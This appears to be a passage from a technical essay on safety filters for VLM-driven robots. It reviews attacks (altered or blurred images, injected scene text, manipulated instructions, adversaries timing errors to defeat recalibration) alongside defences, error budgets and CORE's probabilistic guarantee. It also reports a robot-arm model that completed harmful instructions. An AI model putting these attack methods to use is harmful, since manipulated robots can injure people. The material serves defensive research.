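Blurring the images did almost as much harm as altering them to deceive the models. Four of the five models still attempted 97–100% of the tasks when they could no longer identify the objects, while Gemini attempted 45%. A dirty lens could therefore have a similar effect without any attacker. With altered images, Gemini attempted 85% of the tasks. If each model had the same number of trials, the other four attempted every task with altered images, and all nine that were not attempted were Gemini's.

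The bottles were empty and the power was off. Another neural network judged the attempts, and nobody checked where the objects ended up, so the percentages measure decisions rather than injuries. RoboSpoof also tested models as the nominal policy, with no safety filter. However, a VLM that supplies constraints from the same cameras would receive the same images, and if it mistook bleach for juice, it would have no basis for restricting the bottle.

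*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on VLAs and related systems. In one study it cites, small changes within the camera's view reduced task success by up to 100%. In another, manipulated instructions overrode the safety training of all three robotic systems tested, two of which used older models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The survey also covers attacks that make a VLA freeze and ignore further instructions, much as a flood of false constraints can immobilise a robot with a safety filter.

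These figures measure different things. A robot can fail at a task such as stacking blocks without endangering anyone. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in robots that run on foundation models, adds that the practical effect of misleading context depends on whether it affects the robot's actions, and that evaluations so far cover only particular tasks, platforms and simulated settings. Zhu and colleagues' RoboRisk benchmark includes injected instructions, but it tests the planner, not a source of constraints.

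### Limits the model cannot change

Industrial robots have long relied on protection that no message can alter. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the examples of a cage and a laser tripwire, which work because engineers can map an arm's path in advance. In a filter, the equivalent is a fixed group of constraints that the model has no permission to edit. If K_fixed(x) contains the commands these constraints permit in state x, and K_model(x) those that the model's constraints permit, the filter chooses from

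K(x) = K_fixed(x) ∩ K_model(x)

Even if manipulation removes every constraint the model supplied, the robot must still stay within K_fixed, the set of constraints that don't come from the model. These can include joint limits, a top speed, a maximum force and minimum distances to surfaces, measured with a depth camera.

These fixed limits leave most semantic hazards uncovered, as Brunke and colleagues' trials with a purely geometric filter showed. A designer can cover more of them by assuming the worst about whatever the robot holds. For example, the limits could require the robot to handle every object like a full cup, keeping it upright and moving it at no more than 0.3 m/s. Carrying a sponge 1.5 m would then take five seconds instead of three at 0.5 m/s, and the robot could not pour anything without an exemption.

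Li and colleagues describe another drawback of strict geometric limits, which they call over-refusal. The filter blocks acceptable actions close to a boundary, so the robot completes fewer tasks.

A geometric limit is fixed only if no model decides where it applies. Hu and colleagues' collision filter prevents collisions only with the one obstacle a VLM names, so a wrong answer removes the protection. Park and colleagues' filter stops treating an object as an obstacle when the VLA appears to be reaching for it, which gives the policy some control over its own limits. For K_fixed, it is safer to treat every measured surface as an obstacle and have separate, slower rules for intended contact.

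### Permission to add but not remove

Another defence is to let the model tighten the safe set but never loosen it. The system already needs a similar rule for people, who should have to explicitly approve the removal of any constraint. For the model, the rule can be absolute, so that only an authorised person can remove constraints.

Counting the entries in the list is not enough to enforce this. If the model changes α for a vase from 0.5h to 2h, the list stays the same length but the robot may approach four times as fast. The program has to compare the permitted commands before and after each update and accept the update only if

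K_new(x) ⊆ K_old(x) for every state x

| Change the model proposes | Permitted commands | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| New forbidden region | Fewer | Applies it |
| Lower speed cap | Fewer | Applies it |
| "Caution" becomes "no caution" | More | Keeps "caution" |
| New surface in a list of safe regions | More | Keeps the surface closed |
| Region moves to another place | Fewer there, more here | Closes both places |

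The add-only rule stops a manipulated answer from deleting or moving a constraint that is already active. It does not help if the manipulation happens before the robot first sees the laptop, because the list then contains nothing to preserve. The robot could instead start with every area closed, as in Ravichandran and colleagues' system CORE, where it may drive only on surfaces that the VLM lists as safe. But then the model needs permission to open areas, which the add-only rule does not allow. A designer can let a person approve the main areas once and have the model add restrictions within them.

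Moving objects also cause problems if the regions around their old positions stay forbidden. For example, a 60 cm margin around a person covers 1.1 m² of floor, but after the person walks 3 m, the forbidden area grows to 4.7 m². The margin should therefore follow the person's position as measured by a tracking program, and the model should be allowed only to enlarge it.

The larger problem is that errors accumulate. If the model has an independent 5% chance per answer of calling a harmless pairing unsafe, the chance that the pairing becomes forbidden within 20 answers is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Ordinary mistakes can eventually bring the robot to a standstill, and someone who can influence the model's input can do so much faster.

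Stopping is often less harmful than moving unsafely, as when a robot carrying a full cup stops in front of a laptop, but a robot that stops in a fire exit or while supporting a patient may injure someone. False constraints could also make the robot move. If a new region already contains the robot's hand, the barrier condition requires the hand to leave, at 0.4 m/s if h is −0.2 m and α(h) = 2h. The fixed limits should take priority over constraints from the model. Capping the exit speed would make a false region less dangerous, although the hand would then take longer to leave a real one.

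A designer can also limit how much floor the model may close off before a person is alerted. For instance, if its constraints close more than a fifth of the free floor within a minute, the robot could move to a safe waiting position and call someone. The program must not delete constraints itself to resolve the problem. This alarm doesn't get the robot working again, but the person finds out why it stopped. They should see the new constraints grouped by time and source, since someone who has to dismiss fifty false ones individually may dismiss a real one too.

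### Instructions and text in the scene

Li and colleagues report that VLAs struggle to distinguish what the user wants from text in the surroundings. A robot still needs to read such text, because a wet-floor sign or a warning on a bottle may be the only visible evidence of a hazard. The system can treat text in the scene as evidence about the scene and accept instructions only from the user.

It is easier to enforce this separation in the program than to request it in a prompt:

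1. One model receives the camera images and fills in the fields for hazards. It has no field for commands and can only add constraints.
2. Another model receives the user's words, without the images, and translates them into a template like that of Feng and colleagues.
3. An ordinary program combines the two results, records the source of each constraint and rejects any change that the source has no permission to make.

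The text of a sign then cannot directly reach the part of the system that handles instructions. Brunke and colleagues' design separates the two further, since its language model receives object names from a fixed set of categories and never the image. With CORE, the program should discard the VLM's free-text justification, which could otherwise pass a sign's text to the next model.

Separating the models makes some instructions harder to interpret. A translator that receives no images of the room can't identify which rug the user means by "that one", so the robot has to request clarification or protect both rugs. The two models should run in parallel so that the extra call doesn't increase the distance the robot travels while waiting.

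A fixed format doesn't guarantee that the content is true. The model may still accept a false label on a bottle as evidence. The add-only rule limits the damage because a reassuring label can't lift an existing restriction, although a warning label can add one.

### Independent sensors and second opinions

A misleading image does not change the weight of a cup or the temperature of a pan, so the program can require a physical measurement before it accepts a less restrictive answer. If the vision-language model outputs "empty cup" but the arm measures 300 g more than the cup's empty weight, the program keeps the tilt limit. An infrared camera can similarly check whether a pan is hot.

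Two cameras of the same type are much less independent than two different kinds of sensor, because poor light or a false label affects both. Additional sensors cost money and raise more false alarms. If any of three checks can stop the robot, and each independently raises a false alarm in 2% of harmless cases, the robot stops in 5.9% of them. Some dangers are hard to check with a second sensor. For example, a scale and a depth camera can't distinguish bleach from juice. Li and colleagues cite attacks on sensors, so a second sensor helps most when the same interference is unlikely to affect both.

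A simple program can detect blurred images by measuring sharpness, without a VLM. If the image is too blurred, the robot keeps its old constraints and slows down or stops until the image is clear. Antipov reports that the RoboSpoof researchers call for a safeguard of this kind that works even when the user tells the robot to continue. A sharpness check would not catch an altered image that is sharp.

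Querying several models helps if they make different mistakes. Enforcing every constraint that at least one model outputs misses fewer hazards but produces more spurious constraints, as it does with repeated answers from one model.

RoboSpoof suggests that manipulated images lead most models to the same mistake, so combining models adds little protection against them. If the robot had acted only when none of the five models refused, it would still have attempted 85% of the dangerous tasks with altered images, because only Gemini ever refused. With blurred images, it would have attempted at most 45%, so combining models would have given some protection against poor visibility.

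In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot arm in a loop that never asked whether it should carry out the instruction. It refused none of 15 harmful instructions and completed four. Adding a runtime safety question would have stopped all 15 without flagging any of the harmless controls, although this result is also consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 18%. Such a check prompts a model to use knowledge it already has, which is a different problem from protecting it against manipulation. If the check receives the same false image as the policy, it can reach the same wrong conclusion, so it should also have access to an independent measurement.

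### Why calibrated error rates do not cover an adversary

Conformal prediction limits the error rate on cases that are exchangeable with the calibration examples. An adversary can break exchangeability by looking for a case that the threshold misclassifies. In the earlier dark-kitchen example, someone can raise the VLM's error rate from the average of 5% to 41% by switching off the light, without changing the model or the threshold.

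Feldman and colleagues' formula for changed conditions leads to the same conclusion. With 99 calibration cases, a permitted error rate of 5% and no overlap between the old cases and the new ones (d = 1), the guaranteed coverage is

1 − 0.05 − 99/100 = −0.04

A coverage below zero provides no guarantee. The formula still helps if the designer knows that manipulation can change the distribution only slightly, but an adversary has no reason to keep the change small.

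Recalibrating during operation also has limits. *CoSMO* targets a long-run error rate of 10%, and an adversary could stay within that rate by leaving nine harmless cases alone and causing an error in the tenth, when the robot is carrying a knife. The person or model that later supplies the correct labels also needs protection.

A designer can add manipulated images to the calibration set, but this covers only new cases that resemble them, not an adversary who changes the attack after seeing how the robot responds. Li and colleagues list certified robustness, a proof that bounds the effect of a given class of manipulation, as an open problem for robot trajectories. Without such a proof, a designer who expects an adversary should assume that the model may return any answer the schema permits, and work out what the robot could then do within its fixed limits.

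## Working out what guarantee remains

If the vision-language model cannot change a limit, that limit holds regardless of the model's answers. The rest of a semantic filter's protection depends on those answers being correct, and a short proof shows exactly how.

### The conditional guarantee

Let S be the true safe set, the states that break no constraint a well-informed person would impose. Nobody can write S down in full. The filter instead uses the inferred safe set Ŝ, the states that satisfy every active constraint (S(C) in the previous section).

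The conditional guarantee is that the robot never leaves S if it starts in Ŝ, the filter makes Ŝ forward invariant, and Ŝ ⊆ S. The proof is short:

1. The robot starts in Ŝ and Ŝ is forward invariant, so the state x(t) lies in Ŝ at every later time t.
2. Every state in Ŝ also lies in S, because Ŝ ⊆ S.
3. So x(t) lies in S at every time t.

The barrier theorem establishes the first step but has no bearing on the second, which is a claim about the model, the detector and the room.

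A spurious constraint makes Ŝ smaller, so the inclusion still holds. The inclusion fails if the vision-language model misses a hazard, which makes Ŝ larger, or if it puts a region of the right size in the wrong place.

The inclusion is sufficient for safety but not necessary. If a robot fails to detect a laptop in a corner it never visits, it does no damage, so a run without an accident is weak evidence that Ŝ was correct.

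If the inclusion holds with probability 1 − δ, the robot stays in S with at least that probability. *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles* (2026) uses this argument for moving obstacles. The robot estimates how sharply an obstacle can accelerate and turn, then adds a margin so that the estimate is high enough with probability 1 − δ. This probability applies to any one update of the estimate, so a run with many updates needs a further argument. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) covers a whole run of fixed length by using conformal prediction to decide how much to enlarge the obstacles. Both methods assume that the robot already knows about the obstacle.

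### Five assumptions

For a semantic filter, the guarantee needs five things to be true:

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The model names every relevant hazard | It overlooks a wet-floor sign | Compare its answers with lists that people wrote for many rooms |
| The system locates the whole hazard before the robot reaches it | A depth error shifts the region, or the answer comes too late | Measure the unprotected area and the delay |
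| The robot starts in the inferred safe set | The cup is already above the laptop | Evaluate h at the start and after each update |
| The robot moves as its equations predict | A heavy load lengthens the braking distance | Test the robot at full speed and load |
| The optimisation always has a solution | Two constraints demand opposite movements | Record every step without a solution |

While the robot runs, the program can check the starting state and whether a solution exists, but it has no check for unnamed hazards.

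Each new answer from the model also changes Ŝ. The proof applies between updates and carries over to the next interval only if the robot's current state lies in the new set. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore need what they call safe initialisation, the assumption mentioned earlier that an update never marks the robot's current position as unsafe.

The optimisation has a solution whenever h is non-negative and the map doesn't change, because the equations of motion let the robot stop instantly and standing still then satisfies the barrier condition. A heavier or faster robot could not rely on this, since it keeps moving after the command to stop.

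### An error budget for one episode

Suppose that in 1% of episodes the model fails to name a hazard, in 2% the system puts a hazard in the wrong place, and in 0.1% the filter itself fails, for example because the arm brakes too slowly. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most the sum:

1% + 2% + 0.1% = 3.1%

This is the union bound, which holds however the errors depend on each other. The figure would be 3.08% if the errors were independent, and 2% if the rarer errors occurred only in episodes that also had a misplaced hazard.

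A perfect filter would lower the bound only to 3.0%, while halving the rate of misplaced hazards would lower it to 2.1%. For this robot, another month of work on the detector would therefore help far more than a better proof about the controller.

The percentages must all refer to episodes. If one episode in ten contains a hazard in the robot's path, a model that fails to name a hazard in 1% of all episodes misses 10% of the hazards. A model that missed 1% of the hazards would add only 0.1% to the budget. A reported miss rate of "1%" is therefore ambiguous by a factor of ten unless the report says whether it is a share of episodes or of hazards.

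*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same gap in self-driving cars. Typical safety arguments include a claim about the whole car, such as at most 89 crashes per million miles, and a claim about a component, such as a detector that finds traffic lights in 87% of images, but nothing that connects the two. Salay and colleagues first identify the sequences of misses that would cause a crash in a given situation. For a car waiting to turn left, this could be missing the oncoming vehicle in several frames in a row. They then bound how often the situation arises and how often such a sequence occurs in it.

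The same method works for the laptop. If the robot carries liquid near a laptop in 5% of episodes, and in 2% of those the system misses the laptop on every look before the cup arrives, this hazard contributes 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%.

Each entry also needs evidence. As in the tests of hazard recognition, supporting a limit of 1% takes about 300 independent cases without an error, and supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Simulation can supply thousands of episodes for testing the filter, because the filter's behaviour doesn't depend on realistic images. Naming hazards is harder to test this way, because the scenes have to differ from one another. If the designer establishes each of the three limits with 95% confidence, the confidence that all three are correct may be as low as 85%.

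### Position errors and missing objects

Control theory has a good remedy for some of the errors in this budget. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the estimated state x̂ differs from the true state by at most a known distance ε. Their filter enforces a stricter condition:

ḣ(x̂, u) ≥ −α(h(x̂)) + a + b‖u‖

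The terms a and b are proportional to ε. Together they account for the largest possible change in the ordinary condition when the true state is within ε of the estimate. The term b‖u‖ makes the condition harder to satisfy for large commands, because if the robot's position estimate is wrong, its estimate of which direction leads away from danger may also be wrong.

For the robot hand from the first section, the direction is certain, so b is zero. With α(h) = 2h, a is 2ε and the condition becomes

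u ≤ 2(ĥ − ε)

where ĥ is the estimated distance to the boundary. If ĥ is 10 cm and ε is 3 cm, the hand may move at 14 cm/s instead of 20. The true distance h is at least ĥ − ε, so the command also satisfies u ≤ 2h, the ordinary condition for the true state. Without the correction, a hand whose estimate is always 3 cm too long would end up 3 cm inside the forbidden region while its own data showed it at the boundary.

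Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, showed this on a Segway that estimated its position with a camera. They drove it at 1 m/s towards a limit 2 m from its starting point. They set ε to 0.4 m, based on comparisons with more accurate sensors. With an ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the Segway itself crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the stricter condition, both stayed within the limit.

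The larger ε is, the more space the robot gives up, and beyond some point there may be no command that satisfies the condition. In that case, Dean and colleagues add slack, which weakens the guarantee. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) presents a newer method that constructs the controller without needing the size of the error, though it still concerns errors in the state.

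A 3 cm margin can protect against a detector that places a laptop 3 cm too far away, but not against one that misses the laptop. The filter applies the margin by tightening the function h for a detected object, and it has no h for an object the detector missed. Covering the miss as a position error would require an ε as large as the room, and the filter would then forbid every movement.

A robot can avoid some objects it has not seen if their possible positions are known. At blind corners, the filter in *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person or vehicle may be anywhere the sensors can't see, moving no faster than a known limit. If that limit is 1.5 m/s and the robot's backup manoeuvre takes 2 seconds, the possible positions spread 3 m beyond the hidden area in that time. The filter permits a command only if the manoeuvre would still avoid all of them, so the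 robot slows down before the corner. The proof covers any motion that stays within these predicted positions.

This works because the robot can calculate which areas are hidden. But if the VLM overlooks a wet-floor sign in full view, the robot may treat that area as observed and safe. The closest semantic equivalent is to start with every area off limits, as CORE does, though the same failure occurs if the VLM wrongly judges an area safe.

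*Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles an unknown number of moving objects. Its filter represents the robot's belief about the objects as many weighted particles, each a possible object position. Let Λ be the expected number of objects in positions that would endanger the robot. Under the paper's model, the probability that there are none is e^(−Λ), so for a permitted risk of 5%, Λ must stay below −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051. Han, Chen and colleagues tested the filter in simulation and on an underwater robot.

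The 5% is a probability under the robot's belief, which comes from its measurements. If a detector consistently misses one kind of object, the belief may assign almost no probability to such an object being where it actually is. The method also applies the same safety function to every object, so it accounts for how many objects there are and where they are, but not for what each one is, such as a pot of hot oil.

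### Several looks at the same hazard

A robot usually has several chances to detect a hazard before reaching it. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success, the robot's chance of missing the hazard five times in a row is 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%.

Now suppose that 5% of situations are ones the VLM never recognises, and that it does slightly better in the others, so that a single look still succeeds 80% of the time on average:

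| Looks | Missed if looks are independent | Missed if 5% are never recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

A test with one image per hazard cannot distinguish the two cases, because the first row is the same in both. The designer has to photograph each hazard repeatedly during an approach and count how often all the photographs of a hazard fail.

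*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes persistent misses in vehicle tracking to lasting features of the object and its surroundings that make it hard to detect in successive frames. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated the consequences. When a car followed another vehicle, raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. Even at a low rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short.

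A VLM can also repeat a mistake because it recognises what is in an image but doesn't treat it as a hazard. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three VLMs on 60 pairs of images. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image to be safe, it correctly answered a separate question about what the image showed. Seeing a sign from a metre closer probably won't correct this kind of mistake.

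A group of models still misses whatever all of its members miss. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a calculation from how often pairs of models failed together predicted 2.1%. The sample is small and mathematics problems are very different from household hazards, but the result shows why pairwise failure rates are a poor basis for a safety estimate.

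Better models may not remove the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. The evidence for images is only a small sample so far. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found 11 cases in which three separately trained VLMs were all confidently wrong and barely responded to changes in the relevant part of the image.

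### How CORE bounds the risk

Ravichandran and colleagues' system CORE is the most developed attempt to include unrecognised hazards in a filter's guarantee. Their theorem limits the probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe area to δ, and it relies on two quantities:

- The detection-probability function m(r) is a cautious estimate of the chance that one new observation reveals an unsafe area at distance r.
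- The allowance γ is the share of situations in which the estimate does not hold, such as hazards the VLM never recognises. The theorem assumes the worst in all of them.

The remaining δ − γ has to cover bad luck in ordinary situations. Let r be the distance to the nearest unsafe area that the robot has not yet detected. The robot doesn't know r, but its chance of having overlooked something nearby falls with every observation. Ravichandran and colleagues express this with a score:

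D = c/(r + ℓ)

The calculation sets c to 1 and ℓ to 0.1 m. The score is 0.24 when the area is 4 m away and rises to 10 when the robot reaches the area. The robot has to gather enough observations to keep the expected score at or below c(δ − γ)/ℓ, which is 1 when δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.

The last step uses Ville's inequality, a result about non-negative quantities that do not grow on average. A gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair games has at most a 10% chance of ever holding ten. Similarly, a score with an expected value of 1 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, which is the score at the unsafe area. This bound covers the whole journey, so the designer doesn't have to add up the risk of each step. Adding γ to the bound for the situations set aside gives δ.

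The robot can collect its observations by stopping to look or by limiting its speed. Ravichandran and colleagues chose a speed limit of 0.35 m/s. At that speed, the robot takes about 11 seconds to cover 4 m, the initial safe distance they assume. Each VLM call takes roughly 3 seconds, so the robot can make three observations in that time.

They set the detection probability at 75%, below Gemma 3 27B's 85% accuracy on unsafe regions, to allow for sampling error. At that rate, three independent looks would all miss an unsafe region with probability 0.25³ = 1.6%. The full condition, which also counts late detections, holds for δ = 0.1, so they report that the robot will complete at least 90% of journeys safely.

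### How firm the 90% is

This result depends mainly on the looks being independent. The main text assigns a third of the permitted risk to γ, but the calculation in the appendix sets γ to zero, which the researchers call "not conservative". They also calculate the opposite extreme, where the VLM always fails in 25% of situations and never in the others, and the guarantee falls to 75%. The actual guarantee probably lies between the two, but a set of single images can't show where.

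The timing is less of a problem. The measured delay averaged 4.4 seconds for the VLM and 0.75 seconds for locating the regions, which leaves time for two looks. Both would miss with probability 6.3%, and the 10% limit would still hold by the appendix's formula. However, CORE's depth range is 3 m to 7 m, so a hazard gets the full 4 m of approach only if it is visible from the far end. One that first appears from behind a corner at 3.5 m leaves the range after 1.4 seconds.

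CORE's map creates a larger gap. The calculation treats one correct detection as enough, but a map cell becomes unsafe only when it has received more unsafe points than safe ones. If every look adds the same number of points, at least two of three looks must be correct. The chance of fewer than two is

0.25³ + 3 × 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 16%

which exceeds the permitted 10% even with independent looks.

The estimate of 75% covers only the VLM's answers. It leaves out errors in segmentation and depth, the second entry in the error budget.

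### CORE's experiments

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In six tasks, the nominal controller steered the robot into a dangerous area, such as behind a line of cones or within 1 m of a working forklift. In six others, the controller's route was safe and the filter was supposed to allow it. They ran each task five times from different starting positions.

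The experiments compared CORE with three variants that used the same controller. One received the correct constraints in advance. Another used general rules that a language model wrote before the robot saw the building. The third avoided only physical obstacles.

| Filter | Safe tasks completed | Dangers avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Correct constraints given | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
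| Rules written in advance | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Obstacles only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The comparison strongly supports inferring constraints from camera images. Rules written in advance worked mainly for obvious cases, such as prominent warning signs. Two of CORE's three failures came from the VLM, which recognised the hazards only in later images, too late to keep the robot out. These two runs therefore violated the assumption of safe initialisation. The third failure came from the map.

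On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE avoided the danger in 13 of 15 runs and completed 13 of 15 safe tasks. One of the four failures came from an overly cautious answer by the VLM. The other three came from misdetected objects and misplaced constraints, which the 90% figure does not cover.

Ravichandran and colleagues regard 28 successes in 30 simulated runs (93%) as empirical support for the 90% bound. That result is consistent with the bound, but also with a true success rate of only 78%. The real robot succeeded in 13 of 15 runs (87%), which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

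The test provides even less evidence about γ. The 30 runs covered only six dangerous situations, and CORE succeeded at least once in each. If those six were a random sample of dangerous situations, that result would be compatible with a VLM that never recognises up to 39% of them. Testing γ requires many different hazards, with only a few approaches to each.

### Whether such guarantees help

A conditional guarantee helps engineers narrow the search for errors. CORE's filter enforced its constraints correctly in all 90 runs, so every failure had to come from the VLM or the map. The guarantee also holds for any nominal policy, so a new VLA does not require a new proof. Designers can also replace the VLM with a better one and repeat only the tests of naming.

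The conditions can also change the design. Cosner and colleagues measured an error of 0.4 m and used it as a margin, which kept a real machine within its limit. CORE uses the number of looks per metre to set a speed limit. Without a theorem, a designer would have to find both values by trial and error.

The case against such guarantees is that readers forget the condition attached to them. Brunke and colleagues describe a filter that "guarantees semantic safety", but the guarantee covers only the set built from the language model's answers. In the budget above, 3.0 of the 3.1 percentage points come from sources the proof doesn't cover. A precise percentage can make this worse, because "90%" sounds like a measurement of the robot's safety, although the choice of γ alone can move it to 75%.

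The filter can also hide a shared weakness. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a VLM as a safety layer for VLAs and found that the layer inherited the VLM's blind spots. A proof about the controller doesn't remove these blind spots, but an operator may supervise the robot less closely because of it.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, raise the more basic objection that real risk is seldom binary. With a boundary 60 cm from a person, a robot counts as safe at 61 cm whether the person is standing still or carrying a pot of boiling soup. Their system gives each object a continuous score for its movement, height, sharpness and heat, and steers the robot further from objects with high scores.

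The scores are rough so far. Sharp objects averaged 0.71 and blunt ones 0.58, and when the robot passed an object at 0.8 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s, the score rose only from 0.449 to 0.463. The navigation tests were all in simulation. Zheng and colleagues' filter still needs a boundary where h is zero. A continuous score can improve the robot's behaviour near that boundary, but it doesn't show that the boundary is in the right place.

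The objections are mostly about how people present the guarantee, and clearer wording can address them. The mathematics is sound and useful. But a conditional guarantee alone doesn't justify letting a robot carry boiling water unsupervised, because that decision depends on how often the conditions fail.

### What a safety claim should disclose

Some researchers already state the limits of their results, as Feng and colleagues do for their sampled filter. In a paragraph on the scope of the guarantee, Derajić distinguishes the exclusion of known obstacles, which holds by construction, from the validity of the learned barrier function, which only experiments support. Derajić also notes that the filter may relax its condition, because nobody can ensure in advance that a solution exists.

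A claim about a semantic filter should include at least the following:

- whether the invariant set is the inferred one or the true one, and what evidence connects them
- which assumptions the designers proved, which they tested and which they simply made
- whether each error rate refers to images, hazards or episodes
- how many different situations the tests covered, apart from repeated runs
- what the guarantee becomes if the model's misses persist from one look to the next
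- what the robot does when no command satisfies all the constraints
- the model, prompt, cameras and speed to which the figures apply

For CORE, such a claim could be that a robot moving at up to 0.35 m/s enters an unsafe area in at most 10% of journeys. This limit assumes that each look has at least a 75% chance of revealing a hazard, that looks are independent, and that one correct look is enough to close the area. If the VLM keeps missing a hazard it has missed once, the limit is 25%. Neither figure includes errors in locating a hazard. In tests, the robot avoided the danger in 28 of 30 simulated runs across six situations and in 13 of 15 real runs across three.
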